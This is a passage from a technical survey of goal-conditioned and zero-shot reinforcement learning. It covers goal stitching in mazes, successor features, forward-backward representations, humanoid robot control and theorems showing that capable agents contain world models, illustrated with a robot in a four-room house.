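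When the cellar is the goal, the second recording shows that going east from the study is worth 0, the highest possible value. The first recording shows that going east from the hall leads to the study, so that move is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. Going east from the kitchen leads to the hall and is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The robot now has a value for every move from the kitchen to the cellar, although it has never made the whole trip.

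The contrastive critic has no such step. It learns only from pairs of states in the same run, so it never gets an example that links the kitchen to the cellar. It can connect them only if its embeddings happen to place them suitably.

Park and colleagues tested this ability, which they call goal stitching, in mazes. One set of recordings contains long runs between random places. The other contains only short runs of at most four maze cells, so an agent may have to join up to eight of them to reach a goal. The table compares three methods. HIQL picks a nearby subgoal and then chooses actions to reach it. QRL learns a distance between states. CRL is contrastive reinforcement learning. Each table entry gives two success rates, the first after training on long runs and the second after training on short ones.

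| Maze | HIQL | QRL | CRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point, large | 58% → 13% | 86% → 84% | 39% → 0% |
| Moving point, giant | 46% → 0% | 68% → 50% | 27% → 0% |
| Four-legged robot, medium | 96% → 94% | 88% → 59% | 95% → 53% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 91% → 67% | 75% → 18% | 83% → 11% |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 65% → 2% | 14% → 0% | 16% → 0% |

As expected, the contrastive method lost the most in the large mazes. QRL lost almost nothing when it controlled a simple point in the large maze, which shows that the short runs contained enough information to find the way. QRL did much worse with the four-legged ant robot in a maze of the same layout. Even when an agent knows the route, it also needs accurate distance estimates for a body with many joints.

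QRL's advantage also depends on a predictable environment. In another maze the same size as the large one, some cells teleport the agent to a random exit, and one of the three exits is a dead end. QRL's success rate with the moving point was 4% there, compared with 86% in the large maze. Park and colleagues explain that methods of this type are too optimistic when outcomes are random, because they plan as if they could choose the lucky outcome.

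Scores in later papers aren't always comparable with these. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026), for example, uses a version of OGBench that fixes one goal and relabels all the recordings with rewards for reaching it, so the agent is trained for the same goal it is tested on.

### Goals farther away than any in training

The short-run tests also involve distance, since the goals are farther away than any run extends. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) studied distance directly in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asking when an agent that has learned to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones.

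Their answer depends on the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

Here d is the distance from one state to another, and the inequality means that a detour through w can't be shorter than the best route. The distance may differ in the two directions, as it would for a robot on a steep hill. Myers and colleagues consider a policy that always takes the action leaving the shortest remaining distance.

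Suppose this policy is optimal from every state for all goals within distance c. A best route to a goal up to 2c away passes through a waypoint within c, and the best action towards the waypoint is also a best action towards the goal. The policy is therefore optimal up to 2c. The same argument extends this to 4c, then 8c, and eventually to every state in the environment.

The proof requires the agent to be good at reaching nearby goals everywhere. If it has never practised in one part of the house, the proof does not hold for routes through that part. Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude states that never appear in training.

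One experiment tested the idea in a small maze with 3,000 random runs of 50 steps. Only 14% of possible start-goal pairs occurred together in any run. The method estimated distances from the runs, then shortened each estimate whenever a route through a third state was shorter, and repeated this until nothing changed. The resulting policy kept almost all of its success at long distances. This procedure closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest routes. The calculation finished before the test began, so the agent could look up the distances as it moved.

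Neural networks did less well. Myers and colleagues measured η, the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when the distance doubles. In the maze, η was about 0.5 for contrastive methods that use ordinary distances between embeddings, and about 0.8 for a method that builds in the triangle inequality. If these shares held at every doubling, the agents would keep about 13% and 51% of their success rates at eight times the original distance. The researchers then trained the four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away and tested it on farther ones. Success rates fell for every method, but for some less than others.

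A deeper network can help too. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers, while most work in the field uses two to five. The deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times better than four-layer networks on a range of movement and manipulation tasks.

One experiment tested new goals in a U-shaped maze. The four-legged robot trained on goals at most 3 units from its start and then had to reach goals up to 6 units away, around a wall. With a 4-layer network, it reached only the easiest of these goals, 4 units away. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it did well and sometimes reached the farthest goal.

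The critics' estimates suggest why. In a related maze, where the robot must first move away from the goal, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the path through the maze.

But a deep network can't make up for missing experience. Wang and colleagues had one agent collect data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep and explored widely, but both learners failed when the collector was shallow and explored poorly. Extra depth also made little difference on OGBench's fixed recordings, where four-layer networks often did best.

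### Training towards one distant goal

Agents can explore widely and gain varied experience while pursuing only one goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied contrastive agents that always aim for the same hard goal, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals along the way. In earlier work, agents of this type learned several skills with a robot arm before ever reaching their goal.

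The explanation starts with the critic. Under the assumption that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average embedding of the states that follow, choosing actions for their similarity to the goal amounts to maximizing

E [ Σ γᵗ ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g) ], summed over future steps t.

This has the same form as an ordinary discounted reward, so the agent behaves as if it received a reward in each state equal to the similarity between that state's embedding and the goal's.

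At first all the embeddings are nearly the same, so every state resembles the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, the critic learns to tell those states apart. Training removes what their embeddings have in common, because it doesn't help distinguish them. That common part also made the states resemble the goal, so they now resemble it less. States the agent hasn't visited still resemble the goal, so the agent goes there next. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to the goal, and the agent keeps returning by that route.

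Bastankhah and colleagues checked this account by changing the embeddings. In a maze with four rooms, they gave a patch of floor the same embedding as the goal. The agent visited the patch far more often, and often detoured to it even on runs where it later reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite embedding, the agent avoided that room and found another way round. In another test, they moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal partway through training. The agent headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when the path to the goal itself was shorter.

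The exploration doesn't depend on a neural network, since it also appeared in a version that stored a list of 16 numbers for each state. When the researchers replaced those lists with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal. With the lists, learning about one state also changes how similar other states are to the goal, which the separate scores don't allow.

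An agent can acquire skills that its goal never directly rewarded. In a simple four-room maze, the agent visited 90% of the cells during training. The critic learns from every state the agent reaches, so it also gathers information about how to reach those states. The robot, by contrast, learned only to head west.

The agent's experience still depends on its goal, though. When the researchers added a vertical dimension that was irrelevant to the task, the agent explored only 40% of the enlarged space, while a novelty-seeking agent explored 65%. Ignoring irrelevant states is efficient for one goal but would be a disadvantage if someone later chose a goal among them. The researchers also trained an agent on two goals at once, and it learned to reach both, but this doesn't test whether an agent trained on only one goal will go to another on request.

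Alternatively, the agent can choose its own practice goals. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) built an agent that favours goals it has rarely visited. Once trained, it watches a single demonstration, infers which state the demonstrator was trying to reach and goes there without further training. It outperformed earlier zero-shot imitation methods. The demonstration retargets the agent, although the agent may well have already practised reaching that state by itself.

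### Is this only interpolation?

A sceptic could object that these agents only fill in gaps between goals they have practised. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) note in *Universal Successor Features Approximators* that universal value functions do rely on a network's ability to interpolate between tasks. They combine these functions with successor features, another way to transfer skills to new rewards.

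The objection is largely right for goals between familiar ones. The lava experiment chose its training goals at random from the whole grid, so most test goals were close to a trained goal. Success in that experiment shows only that the agent can use its knowledge to reach slightly new goals.

It is less convincing for the mazes. In a U-shaped maze, a goal on the other side of a wall may be close in a straight line but far away by the open route. An agent that treated nearby positions as similar would run into the wall, which is roughly what would happen if it followed the 4-layer critic's values. The 64-layer agent must have learned something about the layout. The small maze of Myers and colleagues is an even clearer case, since the method that joined short routes could travel between places that no run had connected.

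One could also call this interpolation if the network has learned embeddings in which distance reflects path length through the maze. But then learning those embeddings was the hard part, so calling the result interpolation doesn't make it sound trivial.

A stronger version of the objection is that the goals were seldom new. The contrastive agents used every state they visited as a possible goal, so usually only the combination of start and goal was new. By the strict definition, most of these successes don't involve unrewarded states.

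Another experiment by Schaul and colleagues comes closer. They trained a network on goals in three rooms of a four-room gridworld and tested it on goals in the fourth. During training, the network had learned the values of states in the fourth room for goals elsewhere, but never for goals inside that room. Following its values still led to the three fourth-room goals that the researchers show. The network processed states and goals with partly shared layers, so what it had learned about leaving the room could help it find the way in. That would be less useful where moves can't be reversed, such as through one-way doors. The experiment was also small, and the researchers supplied the correct values.

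The evidence is weakest for places entirely outside the agent's experience. The agent with 50 switches could produce patterns it had never seen because every switch works the same way. A robot entering the locked attic might have no such rule to rely on.

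## Can one round of training prepare an agent for any reward?

A goal-conditioned agent usually takes only a destination as input, so it can't be given requests such as "stay in warm rooms" or "reach the kitchen but keep away from the stairs". A reward function can express these requests, so researchers have built agents that first learn about their environment without a particular task and later take a new reward function as input. These agents often do well on the new reward straight away. But their performance depends heavily on which states and actions their training data contain, and they sometimes fail at goals that an ordinary agent can learn to reach from the same data.

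### Successor features

The successor table from the rat simulations has an entry for every state, which isn't practical for a robot with a camera. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) generalised the idea by replacing the states with features, a short list of numbers φ that describes each step. The successor features of a policy, written ψ, are the discounted totals the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows that policy:

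ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …].

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w, then the value is the same weighted sum of the totals:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

Estimating ψ is the slow part of learning. Once the agent has estimated ψ for a policy, it only has to multiply ψ by the new w when w changes.

Suppose each room in the four-room house has two features, warmth and quiet. The kitchen has (1, 0), the hall and the study both have (0.5, 0.5), and the cellar has (0, 1). After each move the robot collects the features of the room it is in, and if it drives into an outer wall it stays where it is. It has learned the successor features of two policies, always going west and always going east. Under the first policy, the robot moves from the hall to the kitchen and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted totals are 10 for warmth and 0 for quiet. Under the second,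 it moves from the hall through the study to the cellar and stays there, for totals of 0.5 and 9.5.

| Reward | w | Value of going west | Value of going east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth only | (1, 0) | 10 | 0.5 |
| Quiet only | (0, 1) | 0 | 9.5 |
| Both, with quiet counting double | (1, 2) | 10 | 19.5 |

The robot goes west for the first reward and east for the other two, although nothing but w has changed.

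The agent can also combine its stored policies through generalised policy improvement. In every room, it estimates each action's value under each stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If its estimates of ψ are accurate, it never does worse than the best stored policy, and it may do better by switching between policies. The universal successor features of Borsa and colleagues replace the stored policies with a single network that takes w as an input, so the agent can also estimate ψ for weights it never trained on.

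None of this helps if the features can't express the reward. Suppose the robot should earn 1 in the study and 0 everywhere else. The hall and the study have the same features, so no choice of w can reward one without the other. The usual remedy is to pick the w with the smallest squared error. If all four rooms count equally, that is (0.25, 0.25), which predicts a reward of 0.25 in every room. Going west and going east from the hall then both have a value of 2.5, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Its successor features are exactly right, but this w doesn't distinguish the study from the other rooms.

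An agent loses less value when the misfit is smaller. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, give an upper bound on this loss. With a discount factor of 0.9, a misfit of at most 0.01 per step can by itself reduce the value by at most 0.2. The agent can also lose value because its estimates of ψ are wrong or because none of its stored policies suits the new weights. Di Ventura and colleagues also point out that researchers normally choose or train the features separately, with no guarantee that the features will suit later tasks.

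### Learning the features and the policies together

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced a method that needs no features chosen in advance. Forward-backward representations, or FB, start from the expected visits in the successor table, M(s, a, s′), which are different for every policy. The method therefore labels each policy with a list of d numbers, z, and trains two neural networks to split M into a forward part F and a backward part B:

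M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′).

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in which the agent was in s′. F depends on the agent's current state, its current action and the policy it follows afterwards, while B depends only on the state it might reach.

When a new reward r arrives, the agent weights the expected visits by it, as with the successor table. With the split, the value of an action becomes

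Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′).

The last sum is the average of reward times B over the training data, a list of d numbers that the agent uses as z. The policy with label z always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z, and this product is also the policy's own value function for the new reward. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own value function is optimal. So if the split is exact for every z, the agent already has an optimal policy for every reward.

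Training needs no external reward. The algorithm picks a random z, a recorded move and an unrelated state s′ from the data. It adjusts F and B so that the expected visits to s′ from the start of the move equal γ times the expected visits from the end of the move, plus 1 if the move starts in s′. Because each estimate builds on another, the method can in principle join separate recordings into one route. The contrastive critic had no step for doing this.

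A single target is the simplest case. If only state g earns a reward, the average has one term, ρ(g) B(g). Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the agent can drop ρ(g) and use

z = B(g).

To send the robot to the cellar, an engineer computes B(cellar) and gives it to the policy. To make the robot avoid certain places too, the engineer first subtracts a multiple of each place's B from B(cellar).

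This training still involves goals, because every z corresponds to some reward. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore call the method "pseudo reward-free". One common recipe draws half of the training zs at random and sets the other half to B(s) for states s in the data. Like hindsight relabelling, this turns states the agent has seen into practice goals, so the new part at test time is usually the reward function as a whole.

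### When z is too short

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact split needs at least as many numbers in z as there are combinations of state and action. That means at least 8 for the four-room house and 64 for the open grid with 16 cells. A real robot has infinitely many states, but practical systems often use only 50 or 100 numbers.

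With so few numbers, B has to give similar lists to states that the agent reaches in similar ways, and these are usually close together. Suppose B is (1, 0) for the kitchen and the hall and (0, 1) for the study and the cellar, and the data contain all four rooms equally often. A reward in the study then produces the same z as an equal reward in the cellar, so the robot can tell which half of the house to visit but not which room. If the reward is 1 in the cellar and -1 in the study, the two cancel out and z is zero, as if there were no reward at all. Touati and Ollivier saw a milder version in their experiments, where the agents kept their long-range behaviour but rewards blurred into neighbouring states.

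Training B on only part of the state saves space. For Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave B just the position of the player's character. The agent could then optimise any reward that depended only on that position, but it could not have optimised a reward for staying away from ghosts.

The theory gives limited reassurance about the errors that remain. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the split is wrong by ε on average, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.99, the maximum loss is 300ε times the largest reward. An agent with non-negative rewards can't earn more than 100 times the largest reward in total, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below a third. The quantity that F and B approximate averages 100, so their error would have to be below about a third of one percent. Zheng and colleagues prove that when z is too short, the predicted values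 for some rewards are arbitrarily wrong. Both results concern the worst case, and the rewards people care about may be much easier.

Using a longer z doesn't fully solve the problem either. Di Ventura and colleagues measured the sources of error in a gridworld with 104 cells, small enough to calculate them all exactly. As d grew, FB's error from the limits of the split fell, but its error from poor generalisation across tasks rose. Its total error was comparable to that of successor features.

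Training can also be unstable, because F and the policy depend on each other. Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a simpler version, one-step FB, which learns the expected visits only for the behaviour that produced the data. For each new reward, it picks the action that would be best if the agent went back to that behaviour afterwards. It scored 24% higher than FB on average across ten simulated environments, although it isn't guaranteed to find the optimal policy. Like the successor table, it depends on how the agent behaved while collecting the data.

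### Four corners of a maze

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) tested FB on 17 tasks in four simulated environments. The agents learned from ExORL, a set of recordings that other agents had made while exploring without a task. With the most varied recordings, FB scored 928 out of 1,000 for making a two-legged walker stand and 821 for making it walk, but only 281 for making it run.

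In one environment, the agent pushes a small mass from the upper left of a maze to one of the four corners. The table shows scores for two sets of recordings. An agent that looked for novelty collected the first set, RND. The second is a sample of 100,000 moves from DIAYN, in which an agent practised a range of distinct skills. Jeen trained TD3, a standard algorithm, separately for each corner, with the reward included in the data.

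| Method and data | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB, full RND data | 612 | 0 | 268 | 0 |
| Value-conservative FB, full RND data | 454 | 425 | 270 | 0 |
| FB, DIAYN sample | 576 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value-conservative FB, DIAYN sample | 910 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TD3, DIAYN sample | 943 | 796 | 799 | 0 |

The scores above zero vary a lot between training runs. For FB's 612, the 95% confidence interval runs from 313 to 911.

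Jeen traces FB's failures to actions missing from the data. Each update to a value estimate uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. If the data never include that action in that state, nothing corrects an estimate that is too high, and the policy learns to choose that action. In the maze, the predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller or less varied, even though the agents' real scores were low.

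Jeen's remedy, value-conservative FB, lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data, for every z. To test it, Jeen deleted every leftward move from the RND recordings. The remaining moves were still enough to reach two chosen targets. The conservative version reached both, while FB reached neither.

So a zero in the table can have different causes. The RND data must have contained enough information to reach the top right corner, because the conservative version scored 425 there with the same data. In the DIAYN sample, TD3 scored about 800 in two corners where both versions of FB scored nothing, so the method again caused the failure. But even TD3 scored zero in the bottom right corner. The recordings probably contain too few useful moves near that corner, although all of these algorithms would also score zero if the route were too hard for them.

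With 100,000 moves per dataset, FB averaged 99 across all four environments and the conservative version averaged 148. CQL, an algorithm trained on one task at a time with access to the rewards, averaged 128. On the full datasets, FB averaged 256 and the conservative version 267, which nearly closed the gap between them. A larger dataset is more likely to include the actions the policy would choose.

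### From simulation to a real humanoid

The most striking results come from humanoid control. Meta Motivo controls a simulated humanoid body. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), it can imitate motions, reach poses and optimise combined rewards without further training. Its training method, FB-CPR, adds a discriminator, a second network that pushes the learned behaviour towards recordings of human motion.

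In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controllable joints. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, with 40 human motion recordings of several minutes each, and varied the simulated robot's weight and friction so the policy would tolerate differences in the real one. The user can then specify a task as a pose, which becomes z = B(pose); a reward, which becomes the usual average; or a motion, which becomes a sequence of zs, each computed from the next few frames.

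With one set of weights, the real robot danced, moved from pose to pose and got back up after people pulled it to the ground. When Li and colleagues added a reward for walking backwards to one for raising the arms, the robot walked backwards with its arms raised. If a target pose was physically impossible, the robot settled into a natural pose close to it. These were demonstrations on selected tasks, so they don't give a success rate.

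In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the robot's policy with an idealised version that had full information about the robot's body and trained without random variation in the simulator. The robot's policy did about 2% worse at following motions, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at optimising rewards. Part of the drop on rewards may come from the way z is calculated, by averaging over a random sample of the training data. Different samples gave different policies, and for one of the two rewards they examined closely, a few of those policies did very badly.

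Real robots also have to work with incomplete sensor readings. When Jeen randomly withheld observations from a simulated four-legged robot, FB's average score fell from 729 to 117. Giving the networks a memory of recent observations raised it to 673. Li and colleagues likewise give their policy a history of recent measurements and actions.

One of their experiments shows that the policy can contain a suitable behaviour that the formula z = B(g) fails to select. They attached a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and had it try to stand on one leg. With the z from this formula, it lost its balance within five seconds. They then used trials in the simulator to search for a better z, and the robot stood for more than 15 seconds without any change to the network.

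These robots were still trained with rewards. The discriminator rewards movements that resemble the recordings, and other terms penalise movements that could damage the hardware. A pose from the recordings is therefore close to something training rewarded. Later work, such as *P-BFM* (2026), is adding perception. In that system, z describes the intended behaviour independently of the ground, and a policy that perceives the terrain adapts the movement to it.

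### Planning for a new reward

An agent can also handle a new reward by planning with a world model, which predicts the state that follows each action. MuZero's value-equivalent model is poorly suited to this because its training covers only what matters for the old reward. A world model trained without reward isn't biased toward the old reward.

Plan2Explore, from 2020, was an early example. It seeks out situations where several learned models disagree about what will happen next, and uses the experience to improve them. When given a reward later, it can train a policy inside the model. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned mainly from internet video and then from a much smaller amount of robot video. To move a robot arm towards a goal given as an image, it compares sequences of actions and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal.

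Jeen built a planner of this kind for heating and cooling buildings. It spends its first three hours steering the building into conditions where its predictions are most uncertain. It then compares sequences of thermostat settings up to five hours ahead and chooses the one predicted to best combine comfort with low emissions. An operator who wanted a different temperature could change the reward and keep the same model.

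A planner can apply the new reward directly to the states it predicts, so it doesn't have to express the reward as w or z. A robot with a list of adjoining rooms could handle the reward in the study that the warmth and quiet features couldn't express. A planner may also find a route that no stored policy follows. But its prediction errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts all 20 steps of a sequence correctly only about 36% of the time. FB predicts long-run visits directly and needs no such sequence, but it has to learn in advance about every policy it might need.

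Di Ventura and colleagues exclude planning and fine-tuning from zero-shot reinforcement learning because each can produce a policy that the trained representation doesn't already contain. The distinction matters in practice for a humanoid that has to choose an action 50 times a second, since a ready-made policy needs very little computation.

The definition is too narrow for the question of which states an agent can reach. An agent that plans its way to the cellar has used its knowledge to get there, even if the result doesn't count as zero-shot. A low zero-shot score shows that the agent's ready-made policies don't solve the task, but the agent might still know enough to make a good plan. When FB succeeds, its success isn't evidence of search, because the agent only computes z and follows the matching policy.

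The boundary between zero-shot methods and others isn't sharp. Generalised policy improvement compares all the stored policies, which takes longer as their number grows. Di Ventura and colleagues propose to call a method strictly zero-shot only if the time it needs doesn't depend on how many behaviours it has learned. The search for a better z on the humanoid is even further from zero-shot, since it also needed new trials in a simulator.

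### Which states the data cover

Jeen's results depended heavily on the variety of the training data. On the full datasets, FB averaged 389 when trained on recordings of the novelty-seeking agent, 269 on those of the agent that practised skills and 111 on those of an agent that acted at random. Conservative training raised the average on the random agent's data only to 131, so using the data better made up for little of the missing variety.

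Data from a single task are even harder to learn from. Jeen also trained agents on data from simulated robots that had been learning only to run or walk, then tested them on that same task. FB averaged 5, its conservative version 34, and CQL, which was trained with the rewards, 48. FB did badly because an agent that is good at one task leaves few examples of what happens when it does something else, and FB needs such examples to evaluate the alternatives.

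FB does not itself solve this problem. Touati and Ollivier let their agent explore by following policies with random values of z, and state that the method assumes a good way to explore. In the humanoid work, the human recordings help determine what the robot practises, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's range of behaviour depends on these recordings. When they tested it on poses from a different collection, the average error was about a third higher, though the new poses may have been harder.

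Coverage affects even the calculation of z. The average includes only states in the data, so a reward in the locked attic adds nothing to it, and if that is the only reward, z is zero. An engineer with a picture of the attic could compute B(attic) instead, because a neural network will return numbers for any image. But training never connected those numbers to a route, so unless the attic resembles somewhere the robot has been, they are as likely to send the robot to the kitchen as to the attic.

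## What must an agent know if it can reach many goals?

An agent that can reach many goals presumably knows something about where its actions lead, and several recent theorems make this precise. If an agent does well enough on a suitable set of goals, an observer can use its choices alone to work out the probability of every transition in its environment. Those probabilities form a world model, which the observer could use to plan a route to any state, including one that training never rewarded. The theorems don't show that the agent itself would take that route.

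The best-known result comes from *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), also titled *General agents contain world models*.

### What counts as doing well

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent always sees which state it is in. It must also be possible to get from any state to any other, so no action can have permanent effects.

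A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. Each sub-goal specifies states, actions or both, and whether they should occur now, at the next step or eventually. For example, "get to the study at some point, then be in the cellar one step later" has two sub-goals. A goal can also consist of several alternative sequences, of which the agent has to complete only one. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

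The agent follows a deterministic, goal-conditioned policy. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If δ = 0.1, then for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 90% of the best policy's. For example, if the best policy would achieve a goal 60% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

None of these goals has a deadline, which makes some of them trivial. A robot that wanders the four-room house at random will eventually enter every room, so it gets a perfect score on "eventually reach the cellar" without knowing anything about the house. Finding out what an agent knows requires more specific goals.

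### How a first move reveals a probability

Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that going east from the hall takes it to the study 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it in the hall. An experimenter who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- move west first, and then reach the study on at most 6 of the next 10 attempts to go east from the hall; or
- move east first, and then reach the study on more than 6 of those 10 attempts.

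The robot's first move commits it to one of these bets. It must return to the hall after each attempt, but it can always get back eventually, so its best chance of winning depends only on how often its wheels slip. The experimenter then repeats the question with other thresholds.

| Threshold | Chance of at most this many successes | Chance of more | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | East |
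| 6 | 35% | 65% | East |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | West |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | West |

A perfect robot switches at the median number of successes, here 7 out of 10, so the experimenter can infer that the probability is about 0.7. The experimenter only needs to see the robot's first move for each threshold.

An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong threshold, but only where the two bets are nearly even. At a threshold of 6, moving west would give it a 35% chance when it could have had 65%. That is 46% lower, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 can't make this mistake.

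By asking such questions about every combination of state, action and next state, the experimenter can reconstruct the whole environment. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for getting into position and one for the outcome, and the first move adds one more. A bet on 25 attempts therefore has depth 51, and for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. With 100 attempts, the depth is 201 and the error is at most √(0.5/180), or about 0.053.

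A high failure rate weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. An agent with δ = 0.9 may be only a tenth as likely to achieve a goal as an optimal agent. If it does at least that well on every goal up to depth 2,001, the error for P = 0.5 is still at most 0.05.

The guarantee is less useful for rare events. For P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and depth 51, it permits an error of about 0.007, seven times the probability. An agent that treated such an event as impossible could still choose correctly in every bet on 25 attempts. That would matter if the event were the only way into the room we wanted the agent to reach.

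### Goals that end after one step

The bound gives no information at depth 1, where its denominator is zero. Richens and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, such as "be in the study after your next move". Even if such an agent is perfect, we can't use its choices to bound any individual transition probability.

The agent only needs to know which action is best. If it goes east from the hall when asked to reach the study, east must be at least as likely to work as west. The probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01, or equal, in which case either choice would be perfect. A bet on repeated attempts is different because the agent must compare an action's probability of success with a threshold, as well as with the probabilities of other actions.

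### Recovering a model from imperfect agents

The experiment in *General agents contain world models* used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, learned a model from what happened, and used it to plan for each goal. The recovery procedure had access only to the agents' choices.

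It also used simpler bets between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the robot has a 70% chance of reaching the study, it should bet on three successes in a row (34%) over a single failure (30%), but on a single failure over four successes in a row (24%). Those two choices are enough to show that the probability is between 0.68 and 0.72.

The researchers trained ten agents for each amount of experience. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

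| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The agents failed completely on some goals at every depth and with every amount of experience. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that rate. The procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model from the agents with the most experience, because their average failure rate was low.

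Beyond depth 50, longer goals hardly reduced the error. The rest probably came from the agents' own models. An agent that takes 10,000 steps tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If each combination has five equally likely outcomes, estimating their probabilities by counting would leave an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the model the procedure recovered.

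The procedure seems to recover an agent's model accurately. But these agents already had explicit models, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model-free agent would learn one anyway.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that a low average failure rate is enough, provided the average covers all transitions and thresholds. The proof also allows the agent to choose at random. Suppose one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that falls 10% short of the best result wins 67.5% of the time, so it must be choosing the worse bet 15% of the time. The further apart the two bets' odds are, the less often an agent with a given failure rate can choose the worse one.

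This guarantee is weaker in two ways. It limits only the average error, so a few transitions could still be badly wrong. Longer goals also can't remove the part of the error that comes from the agent's failures. If the average failure rate is 0.1, the bound on the average error never falls below 0.1, however many attempts the bets involve.

### Agents that act at random or can't see where they are

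Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still requires the agent to do well on every goal but lets it act at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always wins half the time, which is at least half the best possible rate, and nothing can be learned from its choices. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 at depth 51, compared with 0.105 for an agent without randomness.

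Cifuentes also shows that deterministic agents don't need to be so general. The original bet on 10 attempts has 1,024 alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. A bet between one run of successes and one run of failures has only two, and such bets are enough if the failure rate is below one half. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

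Cifuentes proves that the guarantee for agents that act at random still holds when they can't fully observe their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. For example, a robot with no sensors can use its first move to choose a bet and then move at random. It will eventually have tried to go east from the hall 10 times, though it won't know when. Since there is no deadline, it wins as often as a robot that can see. It only has to know how often its wheels slip, so that it can choose the better bet.

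The example shows that choosing well between these bets requires little skill at getting around. A robot could choose perfectly and still take hours to find the cellar. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for taking too long. It also fails if the goals describe what the agent observes instead of where it actually is, because an agent that always observes the same thing then has nothing to learn.

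Nayebi does define the tests by what the agent will observe, and reaches a different conclusion. An observer can't generally recover the hidden transition probabilities, but the agent must remember enough to distinguish certain histories. Suppose the hall and the study look identical to the robot's camera, and the robot has to predict what it will see after going east. To do well, it must remember enough of its journey to know which room it is in. It can forget which room it is in if no test depends on the difference.

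### Agents that are competent only in places

Requiring an agent to do well on every goal is a strong assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that some imperfect agents can't stay within any fixed failure rate below 1 once goals can be arbitrarily deep. Their argument uses goals that repeat the same task many times. If an agent has 95% of the best possible chance of succeeding once, it has about 49% of the best possible chance of succeeding 14 times in a row (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49).

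The proof covers agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal alone, without randomness. These agents can't remember which sub-goals they have already achieved, so long sequences are especially hard for them. The result is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth. But it makes it less realistic to expect that ever deeper goals, at the same failure rate, will yield an ever more accurate model.

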